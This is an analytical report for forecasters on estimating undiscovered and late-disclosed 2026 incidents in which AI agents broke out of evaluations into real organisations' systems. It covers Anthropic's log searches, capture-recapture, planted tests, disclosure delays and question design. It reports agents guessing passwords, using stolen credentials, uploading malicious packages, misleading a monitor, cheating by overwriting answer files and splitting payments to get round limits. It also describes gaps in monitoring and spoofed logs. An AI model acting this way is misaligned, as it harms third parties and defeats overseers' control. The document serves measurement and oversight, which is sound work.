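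The second search covered about 481 million transcripts. These included all those from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged for signs of internet access, about 2 per cent of the total. The search found the same four incidents, and Anthropic reported no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

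The search found all four escapes again, which is encouraging, but four cases are a weak test. A search with a 47 per cent chance of catching each escape would still catch all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic had also already found these four, so they were probably easier to spot than the average escape.

A developer's own logs may not cover all the known escapes by its models. The UK institute's case involved Mythos 5 but is not among the four incidents, and Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts separately. No one outside Anthropic has published a check of the search. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* relies on Anthropic's account, and METR had apparently not published the results of its investigation by 20 November.

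In the first search, Anthropic found Claude breaking into a real system in about 1 in 23,500 of the runs where it thought internet access was possible. Some of those runs may not have had an open connection, so this rate may understate how often an agent breaks out when it has one. If only 2,000 runs had an open connection, the rate among them would be 0.3 per cent, about 70 times higher. The figure also excludes failed attempts to get into a real system. It does not apply to ordinary use, because Anthropic had instructed these agents to hack and had turned off the usual safeguards.

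In the second search, the four incidents took place in seven runs out of 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million, which is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first rate. The rate is lower because 98 per cent of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, not because Claude became safer between the two searches.

METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and METR promised a fuller update. To calculate an upper limit on the escape rate from that result, a forecaster would need the number of runs and the scan's chance of catching an escape.

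### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many cases are missing from every list. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. Public-health researchers do the same with two incomplete lists of deaths. If list A has *A* cases, list B has *B*, and *M* cases are on both, the estimated total is

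N = (A × B) / M.

Suppose developers find 12 escapes, victims find 9, and 3 escapes are on both lists. The developers found a third of the victims' cases. If they also found a third of all escapes, there were 36 in total. The two lists contain 18 different escapes, so another 18 are on neither. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* calculates the unseen cases directly by multiplying the cases found only by the first source by those found only by the second, then dividing by the cases found by both. In this example, that gives 9 × 6 / 3 = 18.

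Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues applied the method to people killed by the police in 2015 (*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, 2017). They compared official death records with a database that the newspaper *The Guardian* had compiled from news reports. They counted 599 deaths only in the newspaper's database, 36 only in the official records and 487 in both, and estimated that 44 were in neither. The official records had missed more than half of an estimated 1,166 deaths.

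*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for the method, all of which are doubtful for escapes.

| Condition | Why it may fail for escapes |
|---|---|
| Being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other | A victim who goes public gives the developer a reason to search its logs |
| Analysts can tell when both lists contain the same case | Developers often withhold the names of victims |
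| Every case has the same chance of getting onto a given list | A quiet agent is harder for everyone to find |
| The set of cases does not change during the count | New escapes happen, and companies delete old logs |

When the lists are short, a single matching error can change the estimate a lot. If the analysts in the invented example failed to recognise one of the three shared cases, the estimated total would rise from 36 to 54 and the number of unseen escapes from 18 to 35. Such errors are likely with the public databases. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title, and the OECD's monitor picks up some articles that combine several cases.

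Unequal chances of detection are more serious because they can hide the escapes the argument is about. Suppose there are 20 noisy escapes and 80 quiet ones, and that developers and victims each have a 50 per cent chance of finding a noisy escape and a 5 per cent chance of finding a quiet one. On average each party finds 14, and about 5 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 38, when the true number is 100. Most of the overlap comes from noisy escapes, which makes both parties look better at finding escapes in general than they are.

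When a case on one list is more likely to be on the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that the estimate is too high when a case on one list is less likely to be on the other. This could happen if developers mainly found agents that had stayed inside the developers' networks and victims mainly found those that had left. Feldman and colleagues regard the first problem as common. They tested their result by assuming that their lists were as closely related as two lists of killings in Syria, the strongest link they could find in earlier work. Researchers studying escapes have no comparable figure to use.

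The existing public lists would be a poor choice for this method. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that incident databases depend on media coverage and contain too many cases from large, English-speaking AI companies. Two such databases may agree closely because both missed whatever journalists missed. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a similar weakness, since a single research site supplies its largest block of records.

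Lists from developers and victims would be better, provided each list includes only what that party found without help. Adding a break-in to the victims' list after Anthropic has notified the victim would create a false overlap. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. If they were the only victims surveyed, the overlap would be zero and the formula would divide by zero.

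A third list lets analysts allow for links between pairs of lists, but they still have to assume something about the cases that no list recorded. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that every estimate of this kind needs an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones. The data cannot test this assumption, so two models can fit the lists equally well and give very different totals. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues say that analysts should not produce an estimate unless they can justify the assumption from what they know about the data.

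### Why Anthropic's two searches give an estimate of four

Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its second found four, including the same three. The formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents, which suggests that none remain to be found.

When one list contains every case on the other, the estimate always equals the length of the longer list, because the overlap equals the length of the shorter list and the two cancel out. The estimate here would be four whether the searches had missed no escapes or five hundred.

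The searches also do not meet the method's conditions. The same company ran both on its own logs, and both relied on AI to recognise an incident. Both could miss an escape that left no web address in its transcript or looked like ordinary test activity. The first search also could not have found the January incident, because the agents never looked at the batch that contained it.

Researchers who count deaths treat records from the same organization as one source. *Mortality trends in Tonga* combined two sets of records because the same ministry ran both systems, then compared the result with the civil register. Combining Anthropic's searches in the same way would give a single list of four serious incidents, with no second list to compare it with. Four is therefore the minimum number of serious incidents in its logs. To estimate how many more there are, a forecaster would need a list from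 people who looked somewhere else.

### Planting fake escapes

A developer can measure how well its monitoring works by planting fake escapes among real runs without identifying them to the human or automated monitors. If the monitors catch 40 out of 50, their detection rate is about 80 per cent. If they also catch 8 real escapes over the same period, the estimated total is 8 / 0.8 = 10, so they probably missed two. With only 50 fake escapes, the detection rate could plausibly be from 67 to 89 per cent, and that uncertainty alone puts the total between about 9 and 12.

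Anthropic came close to such a test when it showed its monitors the transcripts of three known incidents. Its offline monitor would have caught two and missed the Mythos 5 case, in which the agent's reasoning misled it. Three incidents are too few to estimate a detection rate, since catching two of them is compatible with a rate from about 9 to 99 per cent. A proper test would need many more transcripts, and monitors that had not been built with those incidents in mind.

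Anthropic may already have transcripts that could be planted in the monitors' queue. It built a simulated hacking exercise that an agent could solve only by going outside the permitted targets, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. But in every run where a model did something severely harmful, it seemed to believe that the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic notes that a simulation can be recognisable because an AI wrote the messages that supposedly come from humans. A monitor might notice the same clues and dismiss the transcript as a harmless exercise, or flag it because it looks odd. Either way, the result would be little help in estimating how many real escapes were missed.

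A planted test also covers only the kinds of escape its designers thought of. Before the summer, Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. If it had planted fake escapes in the spring, they would probably not have resembled the ones already happening. Outsiders can reduce this problem by inventing the fake escapes, as METR's researcher did when acting in place of an AI model inside the company.

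The average catch rate can also mislead. Monitors that catch 95 per cent of clumsy plants and 10 per cent of careful ones can average 80 per cent if most of the plants are clumsy. A developer should report the two rates separately, because the rate for careful plants matters more for lasting escapes.

### Asking victims and staff

A survey of companies, modelled on crime surveys, would find only the break-ins that victims had noticed. Anthropic now believes that all fifteen systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check them for malware. Most of these companies would have had no reason to report a break-in, and the one that lost its credentials had not noticed.

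Investigators would learn more by inspecting machines than by asking their owners. They could look for connections from network addresses developers use for testing, or for accounts like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic's agents found in one victim's system. Epidemiologists similarly test blood samples for past infection, since many people never knew they were ill.

Escapes are too rare for a random sample to be practical. Suppose agents have broken into 100 out of a million organisations. A random survey of 3,000 organisations would have a 74 per cent chance of finding no break-ins, even if it detected every one in its sample. Investigators could improve their chances by sampling the places that agents have most reason to visit, such as package registries and sites that host AI models or data. They would find more cases this way, but they could not estimate the rate for organisations in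 general unless they knew how much more likely those places were to be affected.

Staff at AI companies could provide more evidence by reporting escape attempts that a barrier stopped. US aviation has long collected confidential reports of near misses through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, NASA removes their names, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system would let an engineer report that an agent had tried to get through a firewall, even if the employer saw no reason to publish it.

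Such reports would show how barriers fail or nearly fail, but not how often. People choose whether to report, so a rise in reports could come from more near misses or from greater trust in the system. A pilot who narrowly avoids another plane knows it happened, but an AI agent may try to get out when no engineer is watching, so developers would need automatic alerts for blocked attempts before their staff had much to report. They would also have to agree on what counts as one attempt, because an agent that tries the same blocked address 400 times could otherwise produce one report or 400.

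### Repeated surveys of the same places

Ecologists estimate how many ponds contain a rare, easily overlooked frog by visiting each pond several times. If surveyors hear the frog at a pond on some visits and not on others, the pattern shows how often they miss it when it is there. A statistical method called an occupancy model uses that rate to estimate how many of the ponds where they never heard the frog contain it too.

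The same approach could work with test environments in place of ponds. Suppose two teams separately review the logs of 100 environments for signs of an escape. Both teams find signs in 5 environments, only one team finds them in another 10, and neither finds any in the remaining 85. If each team has a chance *p* of spotting an escape that is there, the number found by both, divided by the number found by only one, should be

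p² / 2p(1 − p) = p / 2(1 − p).

Here that ratio is 5 / 10, so *p* is 50 per cent. Two reviews then have a 75 per cent chance of catching an escape at least once. Someone found signs in 15 environments, so the estimated total is 15 / 0.75, or 20. Both teams probably missed the other five.

With two equally good teams, the occupancy model uses the same arithmetic as capture-recapture, but it adds a list of every environment the teams searched, including those where they found nothing. This lets analysts estimate the share of environments with an escape. They can also check whether detection was worse in some environments, such as those with incomplete logs.

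The model assumes that whatever the surveyors are looking for stays in place between visits, which is true of a stored log but may not be true of a running agent. The runs in Anthropic's incidents were short enough that a weekly survey of live machines could easily have taken place after the agent had stopped. The basic model also assumes that surveyors never report a frog that isn't there. The 9.2 million transcripts flagged by Anthropic's initial filter yielded four incidents, so reviewers would have to confirm each finding before putting it into the model.

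Using the same AI model for both reviews would cause a worse error, because the reviews would tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose another 30 of the 85 apparently clean environments contained an escape of a kind that neither review could recognise. The true number would be 50, but the review results would be the same and the estimate would still be 20. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues describe this problem, which more reviews of the same kind would not reveal.

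### Escapes that left no log

An escape might leave no record in the developer's logs, for instance if the company had already deleted them or if the agent was running on copied weights. Logs can also be false. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, noze's summary of METR's August report, 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. The methods differ in whether they could still find an escape whose logs are missing or false.

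| Method | Could it find an escape that is missing from the developer's logs? |
|---|---|
| Log search | No |
| Capture-recapture | It could include the escape in an estimate, but could not identify it |
| Planted tests | No, but a plant that bypasses the logs could reveal the gap |
| Survey of victims | Yes, if investigators inspect the victims' systems or the victims noticed something |
| Near-miss reports | Only if a member of staff saw something |
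| Repeated surveys | Yes, if they cover network traffic or rented machines as well as transcripts |

The methods that could find such an escape use evidence held by someone other than the developer. A package registry keeps records of uploads, and a cloud provider keeps records of which accounts rented its machines, even if the developer has deleted its own. Transluce, for example, found earlier activity in public records. But without the developer's transcript, an investigator may be unable to tell an AI agent from a human hacker using the same tools.

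If an agent left no trace with anyone, none of these methods would find it. Capture-recapture would not reliably account for it either, because the agent would be missing from every list. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* acknowledges this limit in a count of protesters' deaths, where possibly none of the lists covered smaller towns well enough to detect deaths there. The researchers at least knew where those towns were and could have sent someone to ask about deaths.

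## Escapes discovered after a forecasting question has closed

A question about escapes may resolve no because no agent escaped, because an escape was never discovered, or because it was discovered only after the deadline. Nobody can tell these apart on the day of resolution. No wording of the question can account for an escape that is never discovered, but its author can allow time for late discoveries. The 2026 cases give some idea of how much time is needed.

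### How long disclosure takes

The reporting delay is the time between an event and its public disclosure. Bouke gives the month of both for 19 of the 22 incidents in the audit, and the median delay is three months. The table covers ten cases, with exact dates where companies or journalists have published them.

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent that uploaded files in order to cite them | October 2025 | – | September 2026 | About 11 months |
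| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January 2026 | August | 9 September | 7 to 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI agents at RubyGems | 11 May | – | 11 September | 4 months |
| Gemini | May | End of July | 18 September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI agents on a German-language wiki | May | – | Early September | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI agent on an Australian government portal | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September | 98 days |
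| Meta's Muse Spark | July | – | By 7 August | 5 weeks at most |
| Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test | July | – | 4 August | 5 weeks at most |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 18–20 July | 16 July; OpenAI named on 21 July | 5 to 10 days |

The April date for Opus 4.7 comes from Bouke; Anthropic says only that the earliest of the incidents it disclosed in July date from that month. On 7 August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) described the Muse Spark case as already known, so the date given for its disclosure is the latest possible one. The UK institute's date comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

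Three rows differ from Bouke's table. Bouke dates the Hugging Face event to May, presumably because of the precursor on 8 May, but the break-in happened in July. Bouke also dates the public disclosure of the Gemini case to August, when the testing company Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents*. That post did not name Google, and The Record reported at the time that it added nothing to earlier disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026).

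The third difference concerns RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. A member of its security team announced a major attack on 12 May, so the event was public within a day. Nobody publicly linked it to AI agents until 11 September, when researchers said they believed OpenAI's agents were responsible. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, by Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, reported that OpenAI confirmed this. Bouke lists what appears to be the same attack as disclosed in May, with no delay, but for a question about AI agents the delay was four months.

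Each delay includes the time before the developer discovers the incident and the time it then spends deciding what to publish. Anthropic took about three months to find the Opus 4.7 break-ins and six days to publish them. OpenAI took 54 days to detect its agent's activity on the Australian portal, and the public learned of it 44 days later. Slow detection is understandable in cyber evaluations, where the logs are full of attacks that the agent is supposed to carry out. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

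Slow disclosure is more often a choice. Google had known about the Gemini break-ins for about seven weeks when it confirmed them, and said they had not warranted disclosure because they caused no harm. If the newspaper had not asked, the case might never have become public, although both the developer and the tester knew about it.

A larger collection suggests similar delays. IT Brew reports that in Manifold's ledger of 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, the median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days, so about half of the disclosures took longer. Manifold is a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, and its ledger covers any harmful action that the operator did not intend, which is a wider category than escapes. The ledger also cannot include incidents that were still secret when Manifold compiled it.

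### A question with a deadline of 30 June 2026

Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether, by 30 June 2026, any AI agent would have broken into an outside organisation's real systems without a person directing it to attack that organisation. Without the last condition, the question would have been settled before 2026 began, because Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code against about thirty targets and got into a few.

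On 30 June, the question would have resolved no, because none of the incidents public by then appears to have been a publicly confirmed break-in of the kind it asked about. Bouke's table has 15 incidents dated to June or earlier, if Hugging Face counts as July, but only five were public by 30 June. Two were the experiments confined to a sandbox, one was an agent that deleted a production database, and one was the set of cases in METR's spring report. The fifth was apparently RubyGems, which at that point looked like an ordinary attack by human hackers.

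Over the next three months, five cases came out that had happened before the deadline:

- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the Opus 4.7 case.
- On 9 September, it disclosed the January case, a date that The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* confirms.
- On 11 September, OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems attack. The agents had tried to steal users' credentials, possibly without success, but they had also run their own code on the servers of a related site, RubyDoc.info.
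- On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from public online repositories in the other two.
- On 24 September, the Australian prime minister's claim about the government portal became public. Whether the agent hacked the portal is disputed, so this case might not count.

Almost none of this could have been public on 30 June, because the developers learned of four of the five cases only in July or August.

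RubyGems is the exception, because the evidence had been public since May. Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that many of the packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address. Willison found it more convincing that the packages fetched similar files, using similar tricks, to the agents that had taken over the wiki, but OpenAI's role in the wiki case became public only in September. A careful investigator might have suspected an AI agent in June but would have had trouble proving it.

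The correct answer on 30 June was therefore yes, and had been since January. A forecaster who had given a 90 per cent chance of a break-in would have scored badly even though one had happened.

### Why recent months look quiet

The most recent cases in the table of delays were disclosed fastest. Companies may have become quicker to disclose escapes after Hugging Face, but the table would show the same pattern if they had not, because it was compiled in November 2026 and omits any escape disclosed later. For example, an escape in July 2026 that takes eight months to come out will not become public until March 2027.

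Statisticians call this right truncation. It happens when a data set includes an event only if its report arrived before the data were collected. Recent periods then seem to have had fewer events than they did, because many are still unreported. The typical reporting delay also looks too short, because the events with the longest delays are missing.

If the usual delays are known, a forecaster can correct the count with a simple division:

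estimated total = events reported so far / share expected to be reported by now.

Suppose 20 per cent of the escapes that ever become public do so within a month, 50 per cent within three months, 80 per cent within six and all within twelve. The table applies these percentages to four invented months, each with 20 such escapes.

| Time since the month in question | Reported so far | Share expected by now | Estimated total |
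|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 6 months | 16 | 80% | 20 |
| 3 months | 10 | 50% | 20 |
| 1 month | 4 | 20% | 20 |

The raw counts fall from 20 to 4, which someone could easily take for progress in containment. The corrected figures show no change.

The estimate for the latest month is the least reliable, since one extra report would raise it from 20 to 25. The formula also fails when there are no reports, because zero divided by any share is zero. If five escapes had happened in the latest month, there would be a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) that none of them was public yet. The estimated total includes only escapes that will eventually become public. Escapes that nobody ever finds are missing from both the reports and the delays, so this correction cannot account for them.

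A harder problem is that forecasters have to estimate the expected shares from delays that are themselves truncated. In Bouke's table, the median gap between the month of the event and the month of disclosure was zero for the five incidents that were public by the end of June 2026. It was three months for the 15 incidents known by late September to have happened by the end of June. A forecaster who used the June figures would have assumed that most escapes become public almost at once, and would have corrected the count by far too little. The September figure is probably too short as well.

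One solution is to measure delays only among events old enough for slow reports to have arrived, such as those at least a year old. For AI escapes, that leaves a handful of cases from 2025, when agents were weaker and companies disclosed incidents differently. The data also can't be used to measure delays longer than the period they cover. For example, if the earliest known escape happened two years ago, nobody can have observed a three-year delay.

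The correction also assumes that each month's escapes become public on roughly the same schedule, which was not true in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack set off the log reviews, break-ins from January, April, May and possibly June became public within eight weeks of one another. How long each had stayed secret depended more on the date of that unrelated attack than on the break-in's age. On 30 June, no analysis of earlier delays could have predicted this.

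### Allowing for late discoveries

The simplest remedy is to make the reporting window longer than the event window. The question would cover events up to 30 June, but evidence would count if it appeared by a later date, such as 31 December. The known break-ins show how long the reporting window would have had to be for different deadlines.

| Deadline for the event | First public confirmation of a break-in by that date | Days after the deadline |
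|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2026 | 9 September | 221 |
| 31 March 2026 | 9 September | 162 |
| 30 April 2026 | 30 July | 91 |
| 31 May 2026 | 30 July | 60 |
| 30 June 2026 | 30 July | 30 |

A 90-day window would have given the right answer for the May and June deadlines and missed the April one by a day. A nine-month window would have been enough for every row. Later discoveries could still lengthen these times for questions with earlier deadlines.

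Questions about how many events occurred need longer windows than questions about whether any occurred. One confirmed case is enough to establish that an agent broke in, and the first was confirmed 30 days after the June deadline. A resolver counting the break-ins would have had to wait at least 86 days, until 24 September, to hear of all five. Even then the count would have been uncertain, because Anthropic has not published the months in which the other two incidents it disclosed in July occurred.

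A long window makes forecasters wait longer to learn whether they were right, and by then the models in question may be out of date. In a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay out according to the result, the wait also distorts prices. Suppose a share pays one dollar in nine months if the answer is no, and traders can earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere. They will pay at most about 97 cents for it, even if they are certain of a no. The price then seems to imply a 3 per cent chance of an escape, though no trader expects one. A market can avoid this by paying interest on the money it holds.

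With re-resolution, the resolver announces an answer on time and changes it if new evidence appears. The June question would have resolved no at the start of July and switched to yes on 30 July. Forecasters get quick feedback, and a discovery counts no matter how late it comes, but no answer is ever final. A platform that only keeps scores can recalculate them, although people may object when their ranking changes a year later. A market that has paid out real money usually cannot get it back. A question that resolved yes because of the Australian prime minister's claim might also have to switch to no if investigators conclude that the agent never hacked the portal.

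A resolver can also announce a yes as soon as the evidence is good enough but wait before announcing a no. The wait could end when an investigation finishes, such as OpenAI's review of its logs, instead of on a fixed date. This avoids declaring a no while a company is still searching, but it lets that company decide how long everyone waits. Announcing yeses first also creates another selection effect. Suppose a platform has ten such questions, and three resolve yes within two months while seven stay open. Every resolved question is then a yes, and a forecaster who gave each of the ten a 30 per cent chance looks far too cautious. If the other seven eventually resolve no, 30 per cent matches the share that resolved yes. The platform should therefore leave all ten out of its scores until the last one resolves.

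For most questions about escapes, a fixed reporting window of six to nine months seems the best compromise, though the question could still resolve yes as soon as someone confirms a case. Forecasters would know in advance when the question will end, and the window would have caught most of the late discoveries of 2026. The platform can still record later evidence next to the official answer without changing scores or payments. Someone who used the June question to estimate a base rate would then count it as a yes, even if the official answer had stayed no.

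## Whether to resolve questions on attempts, outcomes or reports

Someone writing a forecasting question has to decide what the evidence must show, as well as how long to allow for it to appear. An attempt question resolves yes if an agent tried to escape, even if the barrier held. An outcome question resolves yes only if an agent did escape. A report question resolves yes if a credible source, usually one the question writer names in advance, said publicly that an agent escaped.

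In practice, every resolver depends on reports, because forecasting platforms can't look inside a developer's network. For an outcome question, the resolver treats a report as evidence and may decide that it is wrong, but the report itself settles a report question.

### Attempts

Attempts are more frequent than escapes, so changes in how agents behave show up sooner in counts of attempts. Suppose agents make 100 escape attempts a year and one in 100 succeeds. If better training halves the number of attempts, anyone counting them would notice the drop from about 100 to about 50. The expected number of escapes would fall from 1 to 0.5, which raises the chance of a year without any from 37 to 61 per cent, so a single year without an escape would be weak evidence that the training had worked.

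A developer can also see attempts when they fail. A firewall has to recognise a forbidden connection to refuse it, so it can log the attempt at the same time. If it mistakenly lets the connection through, it may record nothing unusual.

Counting only successful attempts can make badly behaved agents look safe. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, argue that barriers can suppress visible harm while the agents keep trying to break the rules. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), for example, reports that agents running on GPT-5.6 never used a forbidden tool in 840 runs, but it counted a use only if the test environment accepted the call. Bouke, who discusses what appears to be the same experiment, points out that when the software blocks a tool, the count will be zero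 however often the agents try it. The zero alone therefore doesn't show whether the agents behaved well.

The main difficulty with attempts is deciding what counts as one. If the criterion requires intent, someone has to judge what the agent was trying to do, which is hard even with a full transcript. Ivanov (2025), in *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance*, used panels of three AI judges to decide whether models had cheated on a test. The panels misclassified several runs, and Ivanov ended up checking every run by hand.

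Bouke avoids the problem by ignoring intent and counting any action aimed at something outside the permitted set as an out-of-scope attempt. But this includes trivial cases, such as an agent requesting a software library from a blocked website. In one study that Bouke cites, a strict set of permissions blocked at least one action in 33 per cent of 2,051 trials. If every such action counted, a question about whether any agent would attempt an escape next year would resolve yes almost immediately.

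Question writers can exclude most trivial cases by listing the acts that qualify, such as exploiting a security flaw, guessing a password or using someone else's credentials. Outlook India's *OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up At Govt Sites* describes three cases involving US federal agencies. The failed hack of a Department of Education website would clearly count. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, OpenAI's agents only read public information, which would not count. The Census Bureau case is awkward because the agents used a developer's credentials, which they had found online, to fetch data that was already public. It would count because of the credentials.

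### Outcomes

Most people care about outcomes. If an agent copies a hospital's patient records, the hospital suffers the same harm whether the agent meant to escape or misread its instructions. A hundred refused connections do the hospital no harm. Attempts can also rise just because companies run more agents behind the same sound firewall, which would alarm anyone counting attempts even though no more agents were getting out.

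But outcome questions can easily resolve no when the true answer is yes, as would have happened with a question about break-ins by the end of June 2026. Base rates taken from such questions would be too low. Attempt questions have the same weakness, because nobody sees every attempt, but they don't depend on finding the agents that got past the barrier.

Luck also affects outcomes, especially on questions about how much damage an agent did. The internal research model that broke into one company's application stopped after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic later re-ran the model from different points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. A question about whether the agent would do serious damage could therefore have resolved differently with the same model and the same open connection.

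### Reports

Report questions are the easiest to resolve because anyone can check whether a named company or government body published a statement by the deadline. Checking doesn't require access to logs or a theory of the agent's goals, and the answer won't change if someone finds an old transcript two years later. Some users also need forecasts of reports. For example, a regulator deciding how many investigators to hire needs to know how many cases will reach it.

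If a question resolves on reports, its answer depends on disclosure as well as escapes. In September 2026, OpenAI set out rules for publishing cases of misbehaviour, along with reports on six new cases. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), the company gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. It therefore has less reason to publish the tenth case of an agent using a stolen password than the first, and the number of reports could fall as escapes become routine.

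Any OpenAI employee can propose a case for publication, but technical staff decide which to publish, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI said the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". One of the six reports covers 27 separate occasions on which a model inserted unrelated instructions into its own working summaries, so a forecaster could count it as 1 or 27.

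Questions that resolve on reports can also resolve yes when nothing happened. If a question accepted statements by a head of government, the Australian prime minister's disputed claim about a government portal would have been enough for a yes. Requiring a technical account from the developer or the victim would reduce this risk, but it would exclude real cases that neither of them wanted to explain.

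### How an attempt becomes an escape

Bouke's model connects attempts with outcomes. It treats a run as a series of tries at the task. At each try, the agent may complete the task as authorised, stop safely by giving up or asking a human, escape, or carry on. The chance of an escape at any one try is

e = a × b,

where *a* is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its limits and *b* is the chance that the environment lets the attempt through. If *a* is 2 per cent and *b* is 10 per cent, *e* is 0.2 per cent. A blocked attempt does not end the run, so the agent can try again.

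Even a small *e* can add up over a long run. If the chances stay constant, the probability that a run of up to *K* tries ends in an escape is

F = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K],

where *h* is the chance that the run ends at a given try for any reason. With *e* at 0.2 per cent and 100 tries, *F* is 18 per cent if nothing but an escape can end the run early. If the agent also has a 2 per cent chance at each try of finishing or stopping safely, *F* falls to about 8 per cent, although *a* and *b* are the same as before.

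Giving an agent an easy way to stop can therefore reduce escapes. In a cheating experiment that Bouke cites, letting GPT-5 flag a task for a human cut its cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent. Some of the drop may have come from the model trying to cheat less often rather than stopping early, and the published figures don't show how much.

Bouke warns that *a* and *b* each depend on both the agent and the sandbox. An agent's willingness to break the rules depends on the task, the tools it has and whether earlier attempts failed. The share of attempts that get through depends partly on how well the agent chooses them, so a more skilful agent can raise *b* even if the barrier stays the same.

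In the Hugging Face evaluation, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. The figure measures discussion on the board, not break-ins, but it suggests that agents break rules far more often when they can't succeed within them.

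### Two experiments that counted attempts and successes

In Ivanov's experiment, seven models took a five-question quiz about invented facts. The options ran from A to D, but the program accepted only F, so a model could pass only by cheating. Ivanov told the models not to cheat and warned them they were under surveillance. Software restricted access to the folder with the answers and failed any model it caught breaking the rules twice.

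OpenAI's o4-mini tried to cheat in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3, for example by overwriting the answer file. OpenAI's o3 tried in 4 of 25 and succeeded in 2.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Attempts that succeeded | Runs with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 92% | 13% | 12% |
| o3 | 16% | 50% | 8% |

The model that tried nearly six times as often had only one more success. With so few successes, the apparent difference in skill may be due to chance, as Ivanov acknowledges, but a forecaster who compared the two models by attempts alone would have expected a much larger gap in successes.

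The 13 per cent is also not quite Bouke's *b*, because Ivanov counted a success only when the program accepted all of a model's answers. Some models found the hidden answers but then gave up and said they could not solve the quiz. Ivanov counted these as failures, although the models had got past a barrier. The barrier may therefore have held in fewer than 20 of o4-mini's 23 attempts. Ivanov calls the set-up a "toy" example and did not try to make the defences strong.

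Yu and colleagues built a simulated bank in which an agent was forbidden to transfer more than $1,000 at a time or to split a payment to get round the limit. One version of the software blocked prohibited transfers, while the other recorded them but let them go through. When the task required some arithmetic first, the model Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82 per cent of runs in the blocking version and completed one in 41 per cent in the permissive version.

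These figures come from separate runs, though Bouke treats them as attempts and successes from the same runs, which would mean that half of the attempts got through. The software wasn't blocking anything in the runs that produced the 41 per cent, so dividing one figure by the other doesn't measure how well a barrier works.

Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to constraints on execution or enforcement by the environment. The model may also have behaved differently in the two versions. In their example, the model was supposed to move $2,000. It split the sum into two payments in the permissive version but tried to send it all at once in the blocking one, even though the prompts were identical and the settings were supposed to remove randomness. The study shows that Llama 3.1 often broke the limit when it had the tools to do so, but leaves the link between attempts and outcomes unclear.

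### Why attempt rates do not carry over

An attempt rate from a published test is hard to use for predicting escapes at a company, because the company has a different barrier. Suppose agents make one escape attempt in 20 per cent of 10,000 runs, or 2,000 attempts in total. A barrier that lets through one attempt in 1,000 would allow about 2 escapes, and one that lets through half would allow 1,000.

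The attempt rate would probably change too. In the simulated bank, Llama 3.1 broke the limit or tried to in 85 per cent of runs when the prompt presented the transfer as an internal adjustment, but in only 12 per cent when it described an emergency. The limit and the tools were the same. With an ordinary prompt, the rate was 63 per cent for Llama 3.1 and zero for Mistral 7B, another openly available model. Both models were well behind the leading ones by 2026, so their rates are weak evidence about current agents.

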